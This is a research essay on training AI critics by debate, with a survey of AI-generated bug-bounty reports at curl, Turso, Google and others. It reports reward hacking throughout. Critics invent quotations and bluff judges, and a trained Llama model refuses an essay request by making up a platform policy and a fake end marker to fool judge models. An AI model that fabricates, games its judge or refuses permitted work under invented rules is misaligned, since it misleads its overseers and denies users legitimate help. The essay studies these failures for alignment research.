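In their companion post, Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies like an overzealous defence lawyer, because they deploy only the proposer. They use the critic to make the reward more accurate, so they want it to find the strongest attack on each solution. An attack will probably be more effective against a flawed solution than a correct one, so the proposer still does best by being right.

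The experiments partly support the last step. Even when the critic was told to mislead the weakened judge, the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in a normal debate, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

The comparison with a lawyer is generous, though. A defence lawyer may argue for a guilty client but may not forge evidence, and inventing quotations is closer to forgery than to advocacy. Kenton and colleagues concede that their critic fell short of the ideal. It tried to point out specific mistakes, but it also wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge find the solution catastrophically and irrefutably flawed. They had to limit the length of its arguments to stop this from ruining training, and they acknowledge that the limit may also exclude substantive objections.

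Another difficulty is that the critic and the deployed proposer are the same model under different prompts. Discarding the critic's text after training doesn't discard what the model learned while writing it. The post argues for accurate rewards mainly because of the worry that a model rewarded for bad behaviour in one setting, such as a coding agent that learns to tamper with its tests, will behave badly in others. A critic rewarded for fabrication seems to be a similar case. The effect may be small, because the critic's prompt marks the situation as a debate, but accuracy on mathematics problems wouldn't show how large it is.

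The argument also assumes that the proposer needs an opponent trained to win. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, tested this in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored the solution-critique pairs. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the best-scoring of several solutions, or if the critic submitted the most damaging of several critiques.

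On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered the proposer's accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques barely changed the proposer's accuracy further, on programming or on the other two kinds of task. If that holds generally, a designer could get most of the benefit for the proposer without training the critic to persuade.

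Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs. The proposer did no better with a fixed critic than with no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both findings may be right, because choosing among ten or twenty samples applies much less optimisation pressure than a long training run, in which the proposer has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment similarly notes that its method can't reveal tricks that work across questions, and that its results don't settle whether optimising the critic helps. Its main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the debaters worked without private reasoning.

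### When the objections are the product

The argument doesn't cover a critic that audits research papers and sends its objections to the authors or an editor, because people then use the audit itself and there is no proposer to keep afterwards.

The figures from Kenton and colleagues give a rough idea of how such an auditor would behave. At the peak, 74.7% of the solutions had correct final answers, and late in training the critic rarely conceded. So at most about a quarter of its attacks could have identified an error that made the final answer wrong. Some of the other attacks will have pointed out real gaps in the reasoning behind a correct answer. A research auditor should report such gaps, but nobody counted them.

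Suppose this critic objects once to each of 1,000 solutions, and 250 of the objections are valid. A judge with a = 10% and b = 20% upholds 200 valid objections and 75 spurious ones, so 73% of the upheld objections are valid. If training teaches the critic to word its objections so persuasively that a rises to 40%, the judge upholds 300 spurious ones and the valid share drops to 40%. A proposer can still learn from these verdicts because the judge upholds 80% of valid objections and only 40% of spurious ones, but most of the upheld objections an author receives will be wrong.

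If a careful reviewer looks for errors and reports none, the reader has some reason to trust the paper. A critic that objects to everything can't provide this information, and during training the critics in both experiments mostly stopped conceding that work was correct. They might still recognise correct work when asked in some other way, but readers can no longer tell from their critiques.

The harm from a spurious objection also differs between training and published research. In training, an objection that wins one vote in eight slightly lowers the proposer's reward, and the harm averages out over many solutions. A spurious accusation against a published result can take a specialist days to refute, and the harm to the result's author doesn't average out.

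The same problem would arise in one of the uses that Kenton and colleagues suggest. To catch misbehaviour by a deployed model, they propose training it by debate and then sometimes running the whole debate on its work. The critic's objections would then influence decisions about real outputs. A critic that may lie is much less suitable for this, because every correct output that the judge rejects is a false alarm.

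A developer could instead give the auditor the proposer's role. Its list of flaws would be the answer, which a second critic would attack. The defence-lawyer argument implies that this would protect the objections, since they would have to survive an attack and the second critic's claims would be thrown away. Wells and colleagues make a related suggestion, to hold debates over research tasks such as interpreting a set of results. But neither experiment trained an auditor in this way, and the judge would still have to recognise which flaws were real.

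### Would a better judge solve the problem?

A more capable judge helped in both experiments. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic's hacking developed more slowly against the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues' critic bluffed less against the standard judge than against the weakened one. Neither comparison shows whether a good enough judge would prevent hacking altogether. Kenton and colleagues guess in their post that it wouldn't, because they expect strong optimisation to find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent this.

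*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. The study trains models to answer ordinary user requests, so it has no critic, but it tests how reliable each kind of judge remains when models make thousands of attempts to get high scores.

The team used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some directly and others after learning to imitate its written reasoning. They then trained three other models on these smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

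Models trained against judges without reasoning learned to earn nearly perfect scores from them while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This happened with all of these judges, including the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. Using a larger judge only delayed it. Measuring a judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did little to predict the problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 0.88 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 0.86. Giving the larger judge a list of criteria for each request raised its agreement to 0.90, but the model trained against it still learned to hack it.

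Models trained against the reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem, but one of these models, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, earned its scores by deceiving gpt-oss-120b. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade such writing. It then added a false marker for the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gpt-oss-120b judge accepted the invented policy and considered a score of 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout.

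This resembles what the critic learned in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. That critic faulted solutions for not being full proofs, and this model excused its refusals with a rule that didn't exist. In both cases the judge applied a false standard that came from the text it was supposed to evaluate. A critic has many chances to introduce such a standard, because a technical objection often includes a claim about what the work should have done.

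The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The small Llama model scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the section with difficult prompts, it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. It added invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark the competing answer down for not meeting them.

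Liu and colleagues tried to fix the judge by changing its instructions. The original prompt already contained rules against manipulation, based on what they had seen in early tests. They rewrote it to describe this specific strategy and added further rules to the system prompt, which models are trained to prioritise. The gpt-oss-120b judge still didn't recognise the strategy.

Judges that reasoned for about 980 tokens on average led to higher scores from gpt-oss-120b than judges that used 200 or 43. But the highest-scoring outputs were the deceptive ones, so this isn't evidence that long reasoning keeps a judge from being fooled. It may only mean that the judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b came to share more of its blind spots. Reasoning judges that hadn't learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, which gpt-oss-120b could detect.

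The strongest results came from models based on Llama. The two other models did much worse on Arena-Hard, and judges newer than GPT-4.1 may well recognize a made-up policy. The study still suggests that a critic trained against one judge isn't necessarily honest just because a stronger judge from another company approves most of its objections. GPT-4.1 would have given a similarly high rate of approval to a model that refused to write an essay. Testing the critic on work whose flaws the developer already knows is safer, because the answer doesn't depend on what any judge finds convincing.

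## When does a critic flood the judge with objections?

The critics in the last section had one or two turns to attack each solution, so they could win more often only by arguing better. A critic that can file as many objections as it likes can win more often without becoming more persuasive, because each extra objection gives the judge another chance to make a mistake in the critic's favor.

Suppose the judge upholds 5% of spurious objections and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of n spurious objections succeeds is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 objections and 92% for 50.

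Real judges' mistakes are rarely fully independent. If the 20 objections are rewordings of one claim, the judge will probably rule the same way on nearly all of them, and the chance of at least one success stays much closer to 5%. The average number of successes is one either way. A critic that needs only one success therefore benefits from varying its objections, while one rewarded for every success does just as well on average by repeating itself.

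### Three ways to pay for several objections

A designer can reward the critic for each upheld objection, reward it once if the judge upholds any of them, or reward it for each upheld objection and deduct something for each rejected one. The table gives the critic's average net reward under each rule, in multiples of the reward R, for a judge with a = 5% and b = 20%. Filing an objection carries no penalty in itself, and the third rule deducts 0.25R per rejection.

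| What the critic files | Paid per upheld objection | Paid once if any is upheld | Paid per upheld objection, minus rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One real flaw | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| One real flaw and 20 spurious objections | 1.80 | 0.93 | −3.00 |
| 20 spurious objections | 1.00 | 0.64 | −3.75 |

Under the first rule, 20 invented objections earn the critic more than reporting one real flaw does, and 40 earn twice as much as 20. A filing fee removes the incentive to flood the judge only if it exceeds aR, here 0.05R. With any lower fee, the critic earns more with each invented objection it files.

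If the critic is rewarded only once, however many objections the judge accepts, each additional spurious objection gains it less. The nth matters only if the judge has rejected all the earlier ones, so it adds a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹R. A critic that has found nothing real stops at 32 objections with a fee of 0.01R, and at five with a fee of 0.04R. If it has already reported a real flaw, the first spurious objection adds only 0.01R, which even the lower fee cancels. But the rule also weakens the incentive to report a second real flaw, which adds 0.16R instead of 0.80R. Debate training works roughly like this, because one convincing objection is enough to turn a vote against the whole solution.

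A penalty for rejections makes each spurious objection a loss on average once it exceeds a/(1 − a) of the reward, the lower limit from the break-even analysis. Here that is only about 5% of R. This works only if the critic bears the whole loss. If it can abandon a bad record and start again, it can file each objection under a new name, and the third rule then works like the first. A model in training can't change its name, but a designer who sets negative totals to zero would give it much the same protection.

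### When a guess costs almost nothing

The analysis so far assumes that the critic knows which of its objections are spurious. But someone who asks a chatbot to find a security flaw and forwards the answer usually doesn't know whether the flaw is real, and may sincerely believe it is. With no penalty for rejection, a critic gains on average by filing such a guess whenever its chance of acceptance, a + qJ, exceeds k/R.

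Suppose a bounty is $1,000, a generated report costs 50 cents, and the reviewers never accept a bogus report but recognise 80% of real ones. Filing a report then pays if it has better than a one-in-1,600 chance of being right. So a false-acceptance rate of zero doesn't prevent a flood of guesses that are unlikely to be right, although it makes deliberate fabrication pointless.

Cutting the reward does little when the cost of filing is so low. In July 2026, GitHub lowered its public bounty for critical flaws from $20,000 or more to a fixed $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A report that costs 50 cents now needs a one in 20,000 chance of success to break even, up from at most one in 40,000. GitHub also reserved its highest payments for invited researchers, which may matter more than the cut.

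A trained critic faces the same incentive. If a rejected objection carries no penalty, training doesn't discourage even objections that always fail, because they receive the same reward as silence.

### What volume does to the judge

Every objection takes some of the judge's time, valid or not. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week, and the separation d between valid and spurious objections grows with the square root of the time spent on each, as it would if every minute added an independent piece of evidence. With ten objections a week, the reviewer spends an hour on each, and d is 2.5. With 40, each gets 15 minutes, and d falls to 1.25. The effect on the error rates depends on how the reviewer handles doubtful cases.

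| Reports per week | Doubtful cases | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Treated evenly | 11% | 11% | 0.79 |
| 40 | Treated evenly | 27% | 27% | 0.47 |
| 40 | Mostly rejected | 11% | 50% | 0.39 |
| 40 | Mostly upheld | 50% | 11% | 0.39 |

In the last two rows, J and the value of checking a suspicion before filing it are both half what they were. Critics then check less and file more guesses, which adds to the judge's load. When several critics share a judge, those that flood it also reduce the reward available to careful critics. In IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*, Shubham Shah of the security company Searchlight Cyber describes this risk for human bug hunters. He says bogus reports delay attention to serious ones, and skilled people may lose the motivation to take part.

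Overloaded reviewers seem mostly to become stricter. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), a maintainer of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, describes receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, and learning to push back harder. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, also plans to decline more reports of minor flaws. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, he gives the reason that many of these flaws hurt no actual user.

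Nobody has measured whether these reviewers now reject more valid reports by mistake. At curl, some of the change comes from a narrower definition of a vulnerability, not from error. That distinction makes little difference to a reporter whose finding would have counted a year earlier and now doesn't.

A language model judge doesn't tire, and a designer can give every objection its own run with the same amount of reasoning. More objections then cost more money but don't make the judge less accurate. They do reduce accuracy if the judge must rule on all of them in one prompt or within a fixed total budget.

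### When real flaws become rare

The earlier example had a critic raise 1,000 objections, 100 of them valid, before a judge with a = 10% and b = 20%. If only 2% are valid, the same judge produces these rulings:

| | Judge upholds | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid objection | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Spurious objection | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 14% of the upheld objections are now valid, down from 47%. The judge's overall accuracy has still risen slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%, because it is better at rejecting spurious objections than at recognising valid ones, and a larger share of the objections are now spurious. To bring the valid share back to 47%, the judge would have to reduce its false-acceptance rate, a, from 10% to 1.8%.

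The 2% describes the critic's objections, not the work. Better work produces this result only if the critic keeps objecting as often as before. A critic that looks carefully and objects only when it finds a flaw can keep most of its objections valid, however good the work becomes. But as the work improves, the critic has less reason to keep looking.

Agarwal and colleagues study this problem under the name of endogenous monitoring, meaning that the amount of checking isn't fixed but changes as the checker is trained. In their simplest model, the auditor decides whether to challenge an answer without knowing if it is sound. It earns C for challenging a bad answer, loses F for challenging a good one, and pays m for every audit. If a share w of the answers is good, a challenge brings in

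(1 − w)C − wF − m = C − m − w(C + F).

With C = 1, F = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the auditor's average gain per challenge is 0.9 − 1.5w, where w is the share of answers that are good. It gains 0.15 per challenge when half the answers are good and loses 0.45 when 90% are, so it stops challenging once more than 60% are good.

A critic that can inspect the work before deciding whether to object does better than one that can't, but its average reward still shrinks as the work improves. Suppose an upheld objection earns R, each inspection reduces the critic's reward by 0.05R and always reveals any flaw, and the judge upholds 80% of valid objections. Inspecting earns 0.19R on average when 30% of the work is flawed. When only 2% is flawed, inspecting loses 0.034R on average, so the critic does better not to inspect.

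The proposer responds to this as well. If all the work is good, the auditor stops checking, the proposer can then gain by cutting corners, and checking becomes profitable again. Agarwal and colleagues find one point at which neither side gains by changing, where the share of good work is (C − m)/(C + F), or 60% in the example. Only the auditor's payoffs appear in that formula. A harsher penalty for the proposer leaves the share of good work at 60% and merely reduces how often the auditor has to check. (Training doesn't necessarily settle at this point, because the two sides may keep chasing each other around it.)

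When the judge is unreliable, a critic that would otherwise check too little may instead object too much. Let e be the chance that a proposer doing its best still makes a mistake, a the chance that the judge rejects correct work, and b the chance that it accepts flawed work. A challenge to the proposer's work then succeeds with probability a + eJ, where J = 1 − a − b. This is 13.5% if e = 5%, a = 10% and b = 20%. If there is no filing fee and a successful challenge earns R, the critic profits on average from challenging everything as long as the penalty for a failed challenge is below about 0.16R. When flaws are rare, the critic therefore floods the judge with objections if the penalty is small and stays silent if it is large.

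Agarwal and colleagues saw a critic become almost silent during training. One small language model wrote programs, and another, the auditor, could either write a single test meant to expose a bug or abstain. Running the code settled whether there was a bug. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time partway through the run. The researchers attribute this to correct programs becoming so common that inspection was no longer worthwhile.

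That explanation fits the model better than the data. At the end of the run, about 60% of the first model's outputs on held-out problems were still wrong programs, so the auditor still had plenty of bugs to find. The programs may have improved more on the training problems, but it seems at least as likely that the auditor often failed to write a test that exposed the bug, which would also make abstaining the safer choice. A simpler fixed reward kept the auditor active, though the team trained each version only once.

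### How curl's bounty filled with bogus reports

Bug bounties are a large natural experiment in what happens when filing objections is free. A company or project pays outsiders who report real security flaws, and its own reviewers act as the judge. Since about 2024, AI has made reports very easy to write. The best documented case is curl, which Stenberg estimates runs in up to 30 billion places.

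From 2019, curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for each confirmed vulnerability. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them. When Stenberg announced the end of the programme in January 2026, he said reviewers had confirmed more than 15% of reports as real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but less than 5% from 2025.

*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) says that each vulnerability report to curl took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. When 15% of reports were confirmed, the team spent 10 to 80 hours on review for each real vulnerability. At 5%, it spent 30 to 240 hours. Some of the reviewers had only three hours a week for curl.

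curl's developers complain about hours wasted on bogus reports, not about bounties paid for imaginary flaws, so false acceptance had little to do with the problem. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts an example from a talk by Stenberg. A May 2025 report described an attack on the HTTP/3 protocol and included a proof of concept and output from a debugging tool, but the function it named didn't exist and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg spent far too long on the report but didn't accept it.

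HackerOne, the company whose platform handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, but this penalty didn't work. Experienced researchers might care about their reputation, but a newcomer could open another account the following week. Bans failed for the same reason.

Obvious AI output made up about 20% of reports in the first half of 2025, and removing all of it would have raised a 5% confirmed rate to only about 6%. Most of the other failed reports seemed to be written by people, although Stenberg suspects that AI had misled many of those people.

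Curl still had plenty of flaws in 2025, but most of the people filing reports weren't finding them. By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025. This counts against Stenberg's other suggestion, that researchers had found the easy flaws in the programme's first five years, which would make curl an example of the effect of rare flaws.

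### After the payments stopped

The bounty ended at the end of January 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by late April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them were made with help from AI, and 15% to 16% were confirmed. The table compares the two periods, scaled so that 2025 has 100 reports.

| | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
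|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, with a bounty | 100 | fewer than 5 | more than 95 |
| Spring 2026, without one | about 200 | 30 to 32 | about 170 |

The confirmed rate recovered, but the number of reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities still rose by about three quarters. Those reports were more useful than before. By Stenberg's later figures, around 43% of the year's reports described ordinary bugs, which is about half of the reports counted in the last column.

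Better reports didn't reduce the reviewers' workload. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, each typically long and detailed. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg calling this an unprecedented strain on the team. Credible reports need a proper investigation and often a fix, whereas reviewers can quickly dismiss obvious nonsense once they know the signs. On October 26, curl began handling minor flaws in public, partly hoping that outsiders would help assess them.

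Valid objections can also flood a judge when many of them are duplicates. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complaining in May that AI reports had made the Linux security list almost impossible to run, because many people were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws. Many critics built on one model would presumably duplicate each other's objections too, giving the judge more to read without teaching it much more about the work.

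### Programmes that kept paying

Turso, a company rewriting the SQLite database in another programming language, had more trouble with bogus reports than curl did that spring. For almost a year it had paid $1,000 for any bug that could corrupt data, and it had paid five people in total. It ended the bounty in May 2026. In *The Wonders of AI*, Costa estimates that a bogus submission takes perhaps a minute to produce and takes Turso's maintainers hours to read and answer. At two hours, the maintainers would spend 120 times as long on it as the sender.

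Turso had required reporters to extend its testing software so that it demonstrated the bug. This worked well while it took real effort, because the effort discouraged weak reports. AI removed almost all of that effort. One submitter met the requirement only in form, by writing garbage into a database file and then reporting that the file was corrupt. Another reported that the database could be made to run SQL commands, which is its normal function.

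When Turso began closing suspected bot submissions automatically, bots opened complaints asking for a manual review, and the same submission often reappeared moments later under another name. If reviewers might rule differently, each resubmission is another draw in the calculation at the start of this section. Even if none succeeds, each one takes up more of the reviewers' time.

HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026, for a less clear-cut reason. The programme pooled money from software companies to reward people for finding flaws in open-source software and to help fund fixes. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with about 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne cited the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding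 Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. That explanation fits a surge in reports of genuine flaws at least as well as a surge in bogus reports.

Node.js stopped paying bounties soon afterwards, but it shouldn't count as a separate case. The Internet Bug Bounty had funded its payments, and Node.js stopped them because that program paused, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Intel also suspended its bounty in 2026. Commentators blamed AI reports, but Intel has not confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026).

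On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that there had been a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google published no numbers in its announcement, so outsiders can't compare its confirmed rate with curl's.

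Other paid programmes coped with similar growth. HackerOne reported in the spring that submissions across its platform had risen by 76% in a year while the share it confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%, so the number of reports that failed also rose by about 76%. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that paying for valid findings still works, and that payouts in the first half of the year were 26% higher than a year earlier. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Lee's November update for HackerOne, *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), reported that the third quarter was the busiest on record and that the proportion of useful reports was improving.

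The Russian platform Standoff Bug Bounty falls somewhere between these cases and curl. It received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, 126% more than in all of 2025 according to Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026), and accepted 4,700 of them (26%). In the same months of 2025 it accepted 3,200. It received only about 8,100 reports that whole year, so its acceptance rate for those months must have been at least 39%. Although the rate fell, the number of confirmed flaws rated critical or high rose from 792 to 1,334. A programme can confirm a smaller share of reports without becoming less useful, provided someone has time to read them.

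### Was the money to blame?

curl's own document on ending the bounty said that payment gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems, as TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports. The recovery afterwards seems to confirm this, but several other things changed at about the same time.

AI models got better, and bug reports improved beyond curl. When Stenberg asked on social media in April, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they too were receiving more and better reports. Not all of these projects had just abolished a bounty, so the poll, though informal, suggests that curl's reports would have improved somewhat even if it had kept its bounty.

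The payments, the reporting channel and the available models also all changed within a few months, and curl's figures can't separate their effects. On February 4, a few days after the payments stopped, Stenberg wrote that ending them might not make much difference. Stenberg dates the improvement to the beginning of March, when curl returned to HackerOne after a month of taking reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake.

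A flood of objections can happen without payment. At the talk Brockmeier describes, an audience member said that reports to their project had risen by 600%, although it had never offered a bounty. People may report flaws to build a reputation, or because they believe they are helping. For a trained critic, any reward for an upheld objection works like payment, so removing the reward isn't really an option.

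But money probably does attract worse reports. Turso and Google were paying for reports, and bogus submissions overwhelmed them in May and October, when much better models were available and curl's unpaid reports were mostly sound. There is weaker evidence from curl itself. In one week of December 2025, while the bounty was still running, none of the twelve reports that came through HackerOne was confirmed, but Stenberg (2025), in a weekly newsletter, mentions a stream of good ones in the same period, some of them sent by email. Better models improve reports when the sender uses them with care, but they also make careless reports easier to produce, and a bounty gives people a reason to send them.

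In all of these cases, free filing explains the flood of reports better than false acceptance does. Reviewers seldom seem to have paid for a bogus report, so making them harder to fool would have helped little. A small hope of being right was enough reason to file, because someone else did the checking. The bounties are therefore little evidence of how a critic behaves when the judge upholds many spurious objections, as the judges in the training experiments did.

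On November 5, 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, with no bounty hunter involved. They came from a free Anthropic service that curl had joined, which scans open-source projects with AI. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and the fix proposed in the last one would have created the flaw it described.

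Of the scanner's reports, 91% identified something wrong, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. curl had by then raised its standard for minor vulnerabilities, which lowers the second figure. No bounty was involved, so payment per report can't explain the exaggeration. Stenberg is considering leaving the service if the findings stay this trivial. Two months earlier, though, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which under rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours.

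## When does a critic keep quiet about a real flaw?

The people who flooded curl with reports lost almost nothing when a reviewer rejected one. A critic that loses reward with every rejection may do better by saying nothing, even about a flaw it is sure of. Whether it does depends on the false-rejection rate *b*. The calculations so far mostly use a single value of *b* for all valid objections, but judges confirm some flaws much more easily than others, so the critic tends to drop the flaws that are hard to confirm and keep reporting the rest.

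### One penalty, two kinds of flaw

Suppose half of the real flaws in a set of papers are easy to verify, such as a total that doesn't match its column. The other half are hard to verify, such as a choice of patients that biases the result. The judge upholds 90% of valid objections to easy flaws, 40% of valid objections to hard ones, and 10% of spurious objections. The average false-rejection rate, b, is then 35%, and by the break-even analysis any t between 0.10 and 0.65 should make honesty the critic's best strategy. A designer who sees only the averages might set the penalty equal to the reward, which gives t = 0.5.

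A critic that is certain of a hard flaw then loses an average of 0.2R by reporting it (0.4R − 0.6R). The table shows the average reward for other penalties, and how sure the critic must be to gain from objecting.

| Penalty | Reports a certain easy flaw | Reports a certain hard flaw | Invents a flaw | Credence needed, easy | Credence needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90R | 0.40R | 0.10R | none | none |
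| 0.20R | 0.88R | 0.28R | −0.08R | 8% | 22% |
| 0.33R | 0.87R | 0.20R | −0.20R | 19% | 50% |
| 0.50R | 0.85R | 0.10R | −0.35R | 29% | 78% |
| 1.00R | 0.80R | −0.20R | −0.80R | 50% | never reports |

Penalties between 0.11R and 0.67R discourage the critic from inventing flaws without deterring it from reporting flaws it is certain of. But no single penalty in this range makes the critic report hard and easy flaws at the same level of confidence. For example, a penalty at which it starts reporting hard flaws when it is 50% confident also makes it start reporting easy ones when it is only 19% confident.

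The real range is probably narrower, because a judge that can't confirm a subtle flaw often can't rule out an invented one either. If it upholds 30% of spurious objections about subtle matters, the penalty must be between 0.43R and 0.67R. If it upholds more than 40% of them, no penalty can deter spurious objections without also deterring real ones.

### Silence without a penalty

Dropping the penalty removes the loss from reporting a hard flaw, but a critic with limited time still has to decide where to look. Suppose each paper has one easy flaw and one hard one, and the critic finds a flaw with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort spent looking for it. With 2 units of effort and a perfect judge, the critic does best by splitting the effort evenly, and it finds each flaw 63% of the time. With the judge above, it gets the most reward by spending 1.4 units on the easy flaw and 0.6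 on the hard one, which it finds only 45% of the time.

A tighter budget makes the bias worse. With 1 unit of effort, the critic spends 0.9 on the easy flaw, and its chance of finding the hard one drops from 39% to 9%. Below about 0.8 units, it doesn't look for the hard flaw at all. (A word limit on critiques pushes the same way, since a subtle error usually takes longer to explain.)

Training can turn this preference into a lasting habit. Suppose the critic can raise only one objection per paper and at first picks the hard flaw half the time. Under the simplified update rule from earlier, it picks the hard flaw 8% of the time after five rounds and less than 1% of the time after ten.

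A better judge might come too late to bring back the hard objections. If a new judge upholds 90% of both hard and easy objections, the two kinds earn the same reward, and the hard ones stay below 1% of what the critic raises. If it upholds 95% of the hard ones instead, the critic takes 100 rounds to return to an even split. And if the critic has stopped raising hard objections, the judge has none to reward. Rad and colleagues describe the same problem for a model that never produces a right answer.

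A critic that no longer raises subtle objections on its own might still produce them under another prompt. The problem would then be much easier to repair than if the critic had lost the skill.

### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on correct answers, in an experiment that separates what a critic can recognise from what it can get a judge to accept. The critic's reward had levelled off early in their main experiment, and they wanted to know whether it could do better. With this training, it learned to classify solutions reasonably well but made slow progress at bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

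The two suggested explanations, a noisy judge and a stubborn one, would affect training differently. With a noisy judge, a better critique earns more reward on average, but random variation in the verdicts hides the difference, so collecting more verdicts per critique would help. A stubborn judge gives the same verdict on a solution whatever the critic writes. All critiques of that solution then receive the same reward, so the critic can't learn which ones are better, however many verdicts are collected.

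Kenton and colleagues also point out that this critic had a harder job than one in an ordinary debate. It had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, while a debating critic can just look for mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. Another obstacle is that the judge is instructed to rule on the final answer. Once it accepts that a step is wrong, it can't trust the proposer's result and may have to solve the problem itself. A weak judge could therefore understand an objection and still not know how to vote.

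This experiment doesn't show a critic keeping quiet. The critic got no reward for abstaining. The team also didn't analyse its critiques in detail, so nobody knows whether it dropped the objections that were hardest to prove.

### Too cautious or too aggressive

In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), critics became too reluctant to object. A model called the actor answers a mathematics question, the critic says whether the answer is right and gives feedback, and the actor then revises its answer. The critic's reward depends on whether the revised answer matches the answer key. The actor thus takes the judge's place, because a valid objection earns the critic nothing unless the actor uses it.

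They trained a small critic, Qwen2.5-3B, on school-level word problems under three rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
- The change in correctness, so +1 for a repaired answer and −1 for a spoiled one.
- 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the final answer is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic conservative. It caused fewer right answers to be changed to wrong ones, but it got barely any better at getting wrong answers corrected. The third reward made it aggressive, so it got more wrong answers corrected but caused no fewer right answers to be changed to wrong ones. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

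The critic's rewards help explain why it keeps quiet about a real flaw. Let q be the probability the critic assigns to the answer being wrong, f the chance that objecting gets a wrong answer repaired, and g the chance that objecting spoils a right one. Under the first reward, objecting raises the critic's expected reward when qf is greater than (1 − q)g. The second reward gives the same condition, because the critic can't change whether the original answer was right. If f and g are equal, the critic should object when q is above 50%. If the actor is only half as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, this cutoff rises to 67%, so the critic needs to be more confident before it reports a flaw that is hard to fix. Under the third reward, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only 0.2, and these cutoffs fall to 17% and 29%.

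Xi and colleagues explain this more generally: all three rewards encourage useful feedback but not the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To fix this, they first train that ability with a direct reward for correct verdicts. In a second stage, they reward correct revisions, but keep a smaller reward for correct verdicts and penalize the critic for drifting from its first-stage version.

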